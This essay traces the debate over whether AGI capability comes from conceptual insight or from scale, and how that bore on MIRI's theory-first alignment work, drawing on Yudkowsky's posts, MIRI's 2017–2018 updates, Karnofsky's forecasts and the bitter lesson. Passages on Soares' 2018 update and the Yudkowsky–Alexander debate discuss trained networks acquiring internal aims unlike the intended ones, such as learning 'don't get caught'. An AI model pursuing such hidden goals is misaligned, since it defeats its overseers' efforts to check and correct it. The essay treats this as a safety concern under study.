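# Insight or Scale as the Source of AGI Capability, and What It Meant for Theory-First Alignment Research

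## Scale, insight and three claims that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. AI alignment is the effort to make such a system pursue what its builders intend. Around 2018 and 2019, many people who worked on alignment thought that AGI would require new ideas about intelligence, and that larger versions of existing AI programs would not be enough. Some of them, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked on mathematical theories of agents instead of running experiments on existing programs. Their doubts about those programs may not have been why they chose theory. AI companies have since made programs much more capable by making them larger. Whether that counts against the theorists depends on what they believed and on what one calls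 a new idea.

### Networks, training and compute

These programs are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that turn one list of numbers (say, the pixels of a photograph) into another (a score for each kind of object the photograph might show). A network is made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the late 2010s, has about 25 million of them.

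Training sets them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the usual loop. The computer draws a batch of images at random, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its plainest form the step is

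θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η (the learning rate) for the size of the step. This is gradient descent. The baseline that He and colleagues used had 1.3 million images, 256 to a batch, and 120 passes through the whole set, so the loop ran about 600,000 times. The programmer writes nothing about cats, edges or eyesight into it. Language models come out of the same kind of loop, with text in place of photographs and the task of predicting missing words.

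Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculates it for a larger relative of ResNet-50. Processing one image takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps. This is multiplied by two because each step is two operations, by three to include the backward pass, by 1.2 million images, and by 128 passes through the dataset, which gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, took about a twentieth as much.

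Scaling means raising compute, data and model size while keeping the training recipe largely fixed. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In the same analysis, OpenAI named data and algorithmic innovation as the other two drivers of progress and acknowledged that both are hard to track. This may be one reason why arguments for scale have usually come with better measurements than arguments for insight.

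### What AI could and could not do in 2018

Networks had become very good at perception. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best network's first guess was correct for 82.7% of images, up from 62.5% with AlexNet. DeepMind's programs had beaten the world's best Go players. Networks were still weaker at everyday language.

In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected 12,247 multiple-choice questions that people find very easy, each with five options. One asks where you would not want a fox, and the answer is a hen house. People got 89% right, while the best program, built on Google's then-new language model BERT, got 56%.

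Results on an older test, the Winograd schema, looked even worse. In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Guessing gives 50%, and people score close to 100%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that no program did much better than chance in a 2016 contest, and that in 2018 programs based on BERT did no better on a version of the test than always giving the most common answer. The sentences seem to require knowledge about objects, containers and motives, so it was reasonable to suppose that a program would need some organised store of such knowledge, and nobody knew how to build one that worked.

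Someone looking at the field in 2018 had reasonable grounds for thinking that something was missing. There were also signs to the contrary. Talmor and colleagues noted that BERT had already reached human level on SWAG, a test designed to measure common sense by having systems guess what happens next in a described scene.

The best score on the Winograd test then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November, achieved by language models that researchers had first trained on large amounts of text and then adjusted on similar puzzles. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create or promote the test, conceded that it had never measured common sense, rather than concluding that the programs had acquired it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned of this flaw in a 2011 email. Anyone who had said that passing the test would require a theory of common sense was wrong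 about the test, but could still be right about common sense itself. The same ambiguity has arisen with almost every benchmark since.

The view that ideas were still missing remained respectable for some time after that. In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the founders of modern neural-network research, acknowledged in *Deep Learning for AI* that larger networks generally work a lot better, but held that the method had deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". These were the amount of data that networks need, their fragility when conditions change, and their weakness at deliberate step-by-step reasoning.

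### Grades of insight

An idea counts here as a conceptual insight if it yields a capability that more compute under the old recipe would not have yielded at feasible cost. Nobody can run that comparison in full, and the result also depends on the date, because a field needs a recipe worth scaling before it can scale one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this change over time in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in 2024. Karpathy recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked ideas. He said that after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", though "possibly not forever".

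Ideas also come in very different sizes. At the small end are tuning tricks. The baseline recipe in *Bag of Tricks* divides the learning rate by ten after every 30 passes, up to the 90th. He and colleagues replaced this staircase with a smooth curve,

ηₜ = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))η

where t is the number of the current batch and T the total. With a handful of other changes of that kind, ResNet-50 went from 75.3% to 79.29% on ImageNet, while the cost of processing an image rose only from 3.9 to 4.3 billion operations. No one learns anything about the nature of vision from a cosine. A larger network under the old recipe would probably have reached the same score, so a single trick falls short of the definition. But tricks add up: the old network with the tricks beat several newer designs without them.

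The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, is a new architecture, a different way of wiring the network. Most leading translation programs until then were recurrent networks. These go through a sentence word by word and compute each internal state from the one before, so the steps have to happen in order and extra chips cannot speed up the work on any one sentence. The transformer drops the sequence of states. Each position in the sentence produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network compares each query with all the keys and uses the matches as weights in an average of the values:

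Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. All positions can do this at once. On English-to-German translation the smaller transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after an estimated 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. A group of Google's recurrent networks working together had scored 26.3 after about 55 times as much. (Combining networks is an expensive way to gain a point or so, and against single networks the saving was smaller.)

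The transformer does not clearly belong to either side of the argument. It was a new idea, and OpenAI listed it among the notable results that had needed only modest compute. But much of its value lay in making scaling easier, by letting researchers use more chips at once. Vaswani and colleagues also used a few tuning tricks of their own, so the grades of insight are hard to separate even within one paper.

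The largest grade is a new paradigm, such as deep learning, the use of many-layered networks that learn from data. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun contrast it with an older approach in which people write down rules of inference and the symbols that the rules operate on. They won the 2018 Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs", according to the citation reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). But even this new paradigm looks a good deal like an old idea scaled up. In their account of AlexNet's victory in 2012, the network had a few novelties but was otherwise the kind that LeCun had been developing for many years, and they give the main credit to a million labelled images and a very efficient use of graphics chips.

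"AGI needs more insights" therefore means different things depending on what counts as an insight. If tuning tricks count, hardly anyone denies it, and almost no predictions follow from it. If only a new paradigm counts, it is the bold claim that networks trained by gradient descent will stall short of AGI however much compute and tuning they receive. Someone who says in 2018 that a few more ideas as good as the transformer are needed is between the two, and could agree about most of the facts with someone who says that scale is enough. A fair comparison of old predictions has to specify the grade of insight first. If a forecaster never said which grade they meant, there may be no answer to whether they were right.

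### Deconfusion and agent foundations

The ideas discussed so far make AI more capable, but alignment theorists were mostly looking for a different kind of idea. Agent foundations, for example, is mathematical research on what it means for an agent that is part of its world to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. Textbook decision theories usually treat the agent as separate from its problem, like a player looking down at a board. A real agent is smaller than the world it reasons about, must also reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other.

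In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares, who then led the institute, described the aim as deconfusion rather than a blueprint for AGI. By this he meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity. If eight plus infinity equals infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides gives eight equals zero. Soares wrote that he was stuck on this problem at age ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700.

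In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor proposed that two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight new items to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new items with the original numbers 1 to 8, and each old number n with n + 8, leaving nothing over. So infinity plus eight does equal infinity in a precise sense. The argument fails at the subtraction, because taking an infinite collection away from an infinite collection can leave eight things, none, or infinitely many, depending on which things are removed. A student can now learn this in an afternoon without being nearly as clever as Cantor. Soares hoped that concepts like "optimization" and "goal" could be made just as easy to learn.

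### Three claims

Three separate beliefs can lead a person to say that AI needs deeper understanding.

- The capability claim: building AGI requires further conceptual insights.
- The alignment claim: making AGI safe requires deconfusion, however people build it.
- The foundations claim: an AGI that people can align must rest on something other than today's networks trained by gradient descent.

None of them entails another, as a few imaginary researchers may make clear.

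Ines holds only the capability claim. She thinks that networks need some new way of learning from few examples, and that once engineers have it, they will make AGI safe as they do aircraft, by testing and repair. If scaling alone produces AGI, she is wrong about needing a new way of learning, but that gives her no reason to change her mind about alignment.

Omar expects scaling to work, and that worries him. He thinks nobody can say clearly what it means for a network to have a goal, so nobody can check whether training has given it the right one. Of the three claims, he accepts only the one about alignment, and he wants a theory that people can apply to networks.

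Ruth agrees with Omar about both scaling and the confusion, and adds the foundations claim. She suspects that a clearer theory will show trained networks to be the wrong material. Evidence that scaling works is bad news for her because it means the fastest way to AGI is one she considers unsafe, but it gives her no reason to drop her claims about confusion and foundations.

Tomas holds the foundations claim but not the alignment claim. He finds the concepts clear enough, but he objects that no one can read millions of parameters. He would like AGI to consist of parts an engineer can inspect.

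Lena holds all three claims. She expects one theory of intelligence to explain both how to build AGI and how to direct it. The success of scaling would hurt her position more than anyone else's here because, unlike Omar and Ruth, she could take reassurance from the belief that AGI cannot exist without the theory and so cannot arrive before it.

People confuse these positions because the belief that nobody understands intelligence can lead to all of them. But it is possible to build something without understanding it. MIRI's 2018 update contains versions of the alignment and foundations claims, but Soares also wrote there that humanity could probably "hill-climb its way to AGI" without coherent concepts, as evolution had done with brains, which suggests that his view was closer to Ruth's than to Lena's.

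Most of the evidence gathered since then bears on the capability claim. This evidence includes the historical cases behind Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" (his 2019 claim that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge), experiments on how a network's error falls as it grows, measurements of how much progress came from better algorithms, the record of the most advanced systems since 2020, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive. What MIRI and others wrote at the time shows who held Ines's view, who held Ruth's and who held Lena's. The alignment claim has to be judged instead by the arguments for needing deconfusion at all and by what the theory programmes produced. The most direct test of the foundations claim is whether people can understand and steer the networks they now train.

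## What researchers wrote about the path to AGI, 2008 to 2023

According to a common account, alignment theorists looked for deep new ideas because they expected AGI to need them, and lost that reason when larger networks did so well. People tell this story most often about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. What he and his colleagues published at the time supports parts of it.

### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

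In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about how people argued for one kind of AI over another. At the time, even the most enthusiastic promoters of neural networks could point to little more than prizes for reading handwritten digits, and AlexNet was four years away.

Yudkowsky began with the rivalry between logical AI, which was built on hand-written rules and symbols, and "connectionist" AI, an older name for neural networks. Enthusiasts for networks liked to argue that logical systems had failed for decades, so the answer had to lie with their opposite. He objected that one could argue for any technique this way. There are thousands of possible designs, and the failure of one is no evidence that a particular alternative will succeed. He added that networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, and that this alone didn't justify any conclusion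 either.

In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky questioned the high hopes some people had for neural networks because the brain, too, is a mass of simple units working in parallel. He asked why they compared networks to a human brain and not to an earthworm's. He thought that a network trained by gradient descent resembled real neurons about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He suggested that brains may work well because of the selection pressure that shaped their design, and that the neurons may be incidental.

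Many readers have since taken these posts as a failed prediction, with some reason. In a comment under the first post, Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons". In another post he compared AI to flight, arguing that someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will have a hard time building a flying machine, and needs the concept of lift. He also listed ways in which people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the most advanced network algorithms on powerful computers and waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet. He was more willing to grant that an exact mechanical copy of a brain or a rerun of natural selection would work.

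Readers on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts the posts, drew a general lesson from the 7 December post. For a later reading group, MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted the wiki summary, according to which anyone who wants to make actual progress has to "truly understand" what they are trying to make. This is the capability claim, roughly as Lena holds it. Lena expects one theory to explain both how to build AGI and how to direct it.

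The history of flight doesn't really support him. The Montgolfier brothers saw that fabric rises over a fire, and they built a balloon that flew while believing that smoke lifted it. Their theory was wrong, but they had many examples of things that float and glide, and they could keep trying. Neural network researchers after 2012 were in a similar position. They had a rough idea of what helped, and they could run cheap experiments and use a score to check whether the last change had worked.

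Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was attacking a bad argument for networks and never claimed that networks could not work. The posts also support this reading. He wrote that old-fashioned logical systems would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, but he made no such claim about networks. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reposted a summary of the November post that fits this reading, describing the two kinds of AI as "just two different designs out of many possible ones". When Yudkowsky imagined an enthusiast who boasts that networks solve problems and nobody knows how, he replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad, but did not dispute that networks solve problems.

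The best evidence for the defenders comes from a chapter on AI and global risk that Yudkowsky also published in 2008. He called neural networks opaque and hard to make transparent, and complained that their developers had not been thinking about "Friendly AI", his term at the time for aligned AI. His nightmare was that the field would build up a catalogue of mature, powerful techniques that together produce an unfriendly AI, and that nobody could use them to build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work. He was making the foundations claim ten years before MIRI's 2018 update. He would have had little reason to fear this outcome if he had been sure that those techniques could never lead to AGI.

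He was not entirely consistent about opacity, though. In the November post he wrote that a network is in one respect easier to analyse than a logical system, because more of the work happens on the chip, where people can inspect it, and less in the heads of those who type in the symbols. He also admired a legged robot that learned to run in about a minute using a network of about twenty neurons. Its builders had written a separate equation for each neuron after studying the biology closely, and they understood how the whole system worked, so he seems to have disliked networks only when nobody understood them.

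Defenders sometimes add that gradient descent builds most of a modern network without any understanding, and needs enormous amounts of data and compute to do so. On this view, the success of networks confirms that building something without understanding it is inefficient. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about flight, since AI companies turned out to be able to pay for the inefficiency.

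A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts would have come away expecting little from neural networks and a good deal from theory. The posts contain no outright prediction that networks would fail, but it is hard to imagine anyone who foresaw the next decade writing them. One defender, who had the same doubts at the time, reports that Yudkowsky has since admitted he was wrong about the timing. It seems fair to place him with Lena on the capability claim for that year, though Ruth's worry that the fastest way to AGI may be one that nobody can make safe was already in print.

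### AlphaGo and the number of missing ideas

By 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had weakened the capability claim. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that the institute's senior staff had reassessed their AGI timelines. On average, its researchers now thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

MIRI gave several reasons. AI was drawing more talent and funding, leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and such groups were beginning to look profitable. The technical reason was AlphaGo, which within months had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. In its view, DeepMind had applied fairly general, known techniques with a great deal of compute and met "surprisingly few obstacles" at a task that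 people find very hard. MIRI concluded that AI would need fewer "significant conceptual breakthroughs" to match people at other tasks than MIRI had previously estimated.

That conclusion is evidence both for and against the common account. MIRI's researchers had lowered their estimate, so it must have been above zero before, which means they had held some version of the capability claim. Nothing suggests that the estimate had fallen to zero by 2017, and they still put "medium-to-high probability" on scenarios without AGI by 2035. But they were moving towards scale a year before the period when, according to the common account, they still expected AGI to come from insight. They did not give a number for their estimate or say whether a "significant" breakthrough meant one the size of the transformer or one the size of deep learning.

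After changing their minds, they gave more weight to scenarios in which AGI shares features with present-day machine learning, and started hiring software engineers to test safety ideas on such systems. They also promised to explain why a deep understanding of how an AI system achieves its objectives was "likely to be critical for AGI alignment". They therefore still held the alignment claim after becoming less confident in the capability claim, which suggests that they had not chosen theory only because they thought AGI needed it.

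In October 2017 Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," which argued that no event short of AGI itself would convince everyone that AGI was close. The essay cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which 75% of students responded when they were alone in a room that filled with smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everybody know that everybody else knows, so people can leave without feeling foolish. Yudkowsky expected many disputable signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would work like an alarm.

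Part of Yudkowsky's argument was that to know AGI is decades away, you would have to know which insights are missing and how hard they are to find. He thought people would probably learn this only once they had all the insights, and that after the next breakthrough they would still not know how many more they needed. He gave two examples of experts misjudging their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. The examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also say "fifty years" when it really is fifty years. His point was that the two situations feel the same to the people in them, and two good examples are enough to make that plausible.

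Yudkowsky had also asked a conference panel, whose members mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another suggested scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that seemed to require common sense. When a program later did much better on such puzzles, Yudkowsky supposed that the second panellist might be getting nervous. The Winograd prediction seems to have held, since the best score was still 72.5% in May 2019, but it would have failed if the deadline had been a year or so later.

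In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo had convinced him that the learning ability of the human cortex was less impressive than he had thought, and easier to capture with "a ton of gradient descent and a zillion GPUs" (the graphics chips on which networks train). In the same passage, he wrote that AlphaGo's method would "obviously" not scale to AGI. So he thought that something was still missing and that nobody could say how much. This view was too agnostic to count as a prediction either that networks would stall or that scaling would succeed.

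### The update of 2018

MIRI's November 2018 update goes further than agnosticism about the path to AGI. In it, Soares says that humanity could hill-climb its way to AGI without coherent concepts, as part of an argument about why AGI would be dangerous. Hill-climbing here means repeatedly making small changes and keeping the ones that help, without knowing where they lead. Evolution worked this way. It selected genomes for how well they spread, but it produced brains whose aims are only correlated with spreading genes, so people eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that researchers would reach AGI through "huge amounts of gradient descent" and find that it, too, had internal aims different from those they had trained it for.

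Soares argued that people who are this confused might well manage to build AGI, which makes their lack of insight dangerous. Someone who takes comfort in the capability claim could assume that their confusion will stop them. The example of evolution supports Soares only up to a point, because it proves that a blind process can produce general intelligence but leaves open whether anyone could run a comparable one. In 2008 Yudkowsky had granted that natural selection would work but treated this as beside the point. By 2018 MIRI saw the same fact as a reason to hurry.

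The update also contains the clearest statement of the foundations claim from these years. MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Its researchers thought that even after major progress on making current systems robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. They did not expect their alternative to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, and said their algorithms were not going to sort cat pictures anytime soon. MIRI wanted a replacement that people could understand, whereas people who believed that gradient descent could not produce AGI would have had reason to want a more powerful one.

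MIRI qualified this position in a footnote, where it suggested that "perhaps the easiest path to unalignable AGI" runs through the descendants of today's deep learning, "and perhaps the same is true for alignable AGI". The first half fits Ruth, who expects scaling to work and dreads it. MIRI was betting on new foundations, but in the second half it conceded that the foundations claim might be false, and that the best hope for a safe AGI might be a trained network together with a better theory of it.

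The footnote belongs to a passage on whether MIRI's ideas could accidentally speed up AI, where the capability claim reappears in a minor form. Soares described two ways the research might turn out.

- It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating in which the computer carries a lower and an upper bound for every number. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumes, and makes nothing faster.
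- It might resemble probability theory. A programmer can write an image classifier without thinking much about probability, but probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning in the first place.

In the second case, a theory of alignment might suggest new ways to build more powerful AI. MIRI found this plausible enough to keep most of its results secret by default, so it must have thought that conceptual insight could still matter to capability. Soares added that the worry mattered less if deep learning was already about to produce AGI, and that MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come.

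### Expectations outside MIRI

MIRI's expectations look less unusual when compared with those of outsiders. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, saw "a live possibility" that further work on deep learning, with perhaps one to three future breakthroughs "comparable in scope and generality to deep learning", would let AI outperform people in a large number of intellectual domains. Three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, advised him on the technical questions. He cautioned that they were early in their careers and did not represent the field.

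From such conversations he gathered that the number of core problems left was not clearly large, that several of them might share a solution, and that extensions of deep learning might solve many. As one that could prove very difficult and slow everything down, he named unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from data that nobody has labelled. (Training networks to predict missing words in ordinary text later proved to be a very productive way of doing it.)

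Karnofsky took near-term AGI seriously even though he allowed that it might require as many as three breakthroughs comparable to deep learning, each of them a new paradigm. A year later MIRI lowered its own estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI would require, but it never published the number or specified how large the breakthroughs would be. It is therefore unclear whether MIRI expected AGI to require more new ideas than Karnofsky did.

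Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, is reputed to have bet early on what the field calls a "big blob of compute". He published little about it at the time, so the bet is hard to date or to state exactly. His part in Karnofsky's 2016 estimate is some evidence of it, but the estimate was Karnofsky's, and it allowed for breakthroughs as well as compute. By one later account, Amodei seemed to expect in 2013 that networks would not tend to have goals of their own, or that people could easily confine them to answering questions. If so, he was confident about alignment before the field had much evidence, and his good guess about compute does not show that this confidence was justified.

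In early public writings, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because he extrapolated the growth of computing power. He also relied on insight from neuroscience, since he believed that neuroscientists were finally working out how the brain produces intelligence. The extrapolation has held up much better than the reliance on neuroscience, little of which is used in the transformer. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, probably came closest to describing AGI without any new ideas, and he coined the term "prosaic AI" for AGI built from known techniques.

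### Yudkowsky after GPT-3

In 2021, a year after GPT-3, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, discussed at length in writing how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky, though a theorist, argued for the power of scale. He held that AI should pull ahead faster than human brains had, because brains "don't scale and mesh", while with AI "you could just run more and more of it". Ngo said he had come to believe this less after looking into the details. At the time, it was hard to make a trained network use more compute at runtime. The argument bears mainly on what happens once a capable AI exists, and only weakly on whether scaling would produce one.

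Around the same time, Yudkowsky criticised forecasts that start from the size of the human brain, and there he wrote more about missing ideas. He thought three decades were enough for several big shifts in such a crowded field, so anyone who forecast AGI for 2050 should not assume that researchers would still be using the networks of that time. But if the world ended in 2025, the technology responsible might be very similar to what already existed. He expected new paradigms if there was time for them, but he did not say that AGI required one, and only that would be a claim about the source of its capability.

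Yudkowsky's debate with the blogger Scott Alexander includes a passage about the goals a large network would have, which readers could easily mistake for a claim that scale would not make it capable. Alexander asked whether an engineer could take a network with the size and structure of a brain, give it the experiences of a child, and get a mind that had learned "don't steal" and not merely "don't get caught". Yudkowsky said no. The human genome carries about 7.5 megabytes of information about how to wire a brain, which selection put there over millions of generations, and he argued that no use of gradient descent, even on 100 quadrillion neurons, would produce a mind like an evolved human's. The network he described might be very capable and still have the wrong goals, whereas one that stalled would be good news for someone with his fears.

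In 2008 he warned that a network would not gain a brain's intelligence by resembling a brain, and his critics see a similar argument in his later warning that it would not gain a person's values by resembling a person. They think the first warning misled him and that he should be less sure of the second. This is a reasonable argument for discounting his confidence, but it doesn't settle whether the second warning is correct. A network could match human abilities without sharing human motives, and the evidence on that has to come from networks themselves.

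By his 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky retained little of the capability claim. He described modern AI as huge, inscrutable matrices of numbers that people nudge towards better performance until they start working. He said that companies racing to scale AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity, and that nobody could calculate when. His "wild guess" was that it would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Even two such breakthroughs would be less than the low end of Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, if one paradigm is worth more than two architectures. Yudkowsky still complained, as he had since 2008, that nobody understands what is inside the networks.

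### How far the common account holds

The common account is right that MIRI's leading figures expected AGI to need new ideas, but wrong about why MIRI worked on theory. Yudkowsky clearly leaned toward that expectation in 2008, and MIRI still thought enough new ideas were needed that AlphaGo lowered its estimate. By 2017 and 2018, MIRI was defending its research with the alignment and foundations claims, and it grew more anxious to do the research as it came to think that AGI needed fewer ideas. MIRI's published position in those years was mostly Ruth's, whereas the common account attributes Lena's position to it.

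Timing connects the claims about capability and alignment, though critics and defenders tend not to mention it. Soares thought that researchers had to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others. He also thought that good engineers could now speed up MIRI's newer lines of work, and the institute was hiring them, but steps that have to come in order still take time. MIRI's programme was therefore a sensible bet only if AGI was far enough away, and one reason to think it was far away was that breakthroughs were still missing. In 2018 MIRI called it "very possible" that it could resolve enough confusion before anyone built AGI. The argument that alignment needs theory did not depend on AGI needing breakthroughs, but the plan to supply that theory in time partly depended on it. The success of scaling therefore damaged MIRI's strategy without refuting its view of the problem.

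All this evidence comes from a few people. Soares said that staff had assembled the 2018 update from many contributions and that he endorsed the result. Both updates mention disagreement about timelines, but neither breaks the views down by person, so we can't tell from them what an individual mathematician working on agent foundations expected, and some may well have agreed with Lena.

In 2017, MIRI began keeping its exploratory research private, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer, and in 2018 it made this the default for most of its results. That concern gave MIRI a reason not to disclose which techniques it found promising, so its publications may understate how seriously its researchers took deep learning or omit ideas they believed AGI would need.

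One defender has applied similar reasoning to 2008 and suggested that even if Yudkowsky had seen the promise of neural networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing. Critics reply that he could then have avoided the subject instead of mocking it. He could also have published a hash of his prediction, a short code computed from the text that hides its contents but lets the writer prove them later. No such hash has turned up, so there is no good reason to credit him with private foresight.

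## The historical cases behind the bitter lesson

In March 2019, four months after MIRI's update, Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, which became the best-known argument for scale. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods eventually beat built-in human knowledge by a large margin.

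Sutton explained this pattern by the length of a research project. Available compute hardly changes during a project, so researchers get better results by building what they know into their programs. These programs improve for a while and then level off. A little later, compute is much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes them. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had preferred the approach that lost.

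He supported this with four cases but gave no compute figures for them. The figures below come from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote critical notes on the essay, from Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, and from OpenAI's 2018 analysis.

| Case | What lost | What won | Compute the winner used | What else the winner needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Programs modelled on human understanding of chess | Deep search (Deep Blue) | About 200 million positions a second during play | Custom chips and about 8,000 features for judging positions |
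| Go, 2016–2017 | Hand-written Go knowledge | Search and learning (AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero) | Over 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaGo Zero | A new kind of search, and networks to guide it |
| Speech, from the 1970s | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, later deep learning | No figure | A statistical model of speech, later very large training sets |
| Vision, 2012 | Hand-designed edge and feature detectors | Deep convolutional networks (AlexNet) | About 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train | Convolution and a million labelled images |

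### Chess

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his account, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, calling its method "brute force" and complaining that people don't play chess that way.

Nielsen agrees about the search but points out how much chess knowledge Deep Blue's builders had put in. One of its 8,000 features concerns rooks. A rook is strong on an open file (a column of the board), but a pawn in the way normally cancels the advantage. If that pawn might capture an enemy pawn, however, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Its builders considered this critical in the second game of the match. Many other features came from experts who had studied the games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

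So both the winning and losing sides in 1997 used human knowledge. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which fits Sutton's claim. But Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton says that general methods "ultimately" win, which Nielsen complains could mean in five years or a hundred. Anyone trying to predict whether AGI will arrive before a theory of alignment needs to know how long it will take.

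### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go took another twenty years, only partly because it needed faster chips. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per turn and a length of about 80 moves, and Go about 250 legal moves per turn and a length of about 150. That makes more than 10¹²³ possible sequences in chess and more than 10³⁵⁹ in Go, too many for any program to search in full. Chess programs look some way ahead and then score the position they have reached, but nobody knew how to write a good scoring function for Go.

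Monte Carlo tree search got around this. A program using it plays many quick games from a position to the end, counts the wins, and plays more of these games from moves that are doing well. Programs that combined it with hand-written Go features reached strong amateur level.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep networks in three steps.

- A policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts from 30 million positions. It was right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.
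- A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its parameters to win more often. It beat the original in over 80% of games.
- A value network learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

The value network came close to the accuracy of playing out many games with the stronger policy network while using 1/15,000 of the computation, so an idea replaced a very large amount of hardware. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 a version running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016, and MIRI lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs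 were still missing.

AlphaGo still leaned on human games. Inside the search, the network that imitated people even worked better than the stronger one that had learned by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Its successor had no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used one network for both jobs. Given a position s, the network produces a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of the result (v). The program then runs 1,600 simulations before each move. In each simulation it goes down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average forecast found so far beyond that move, and U is a bonus for exploring:

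U(s, a) = k P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

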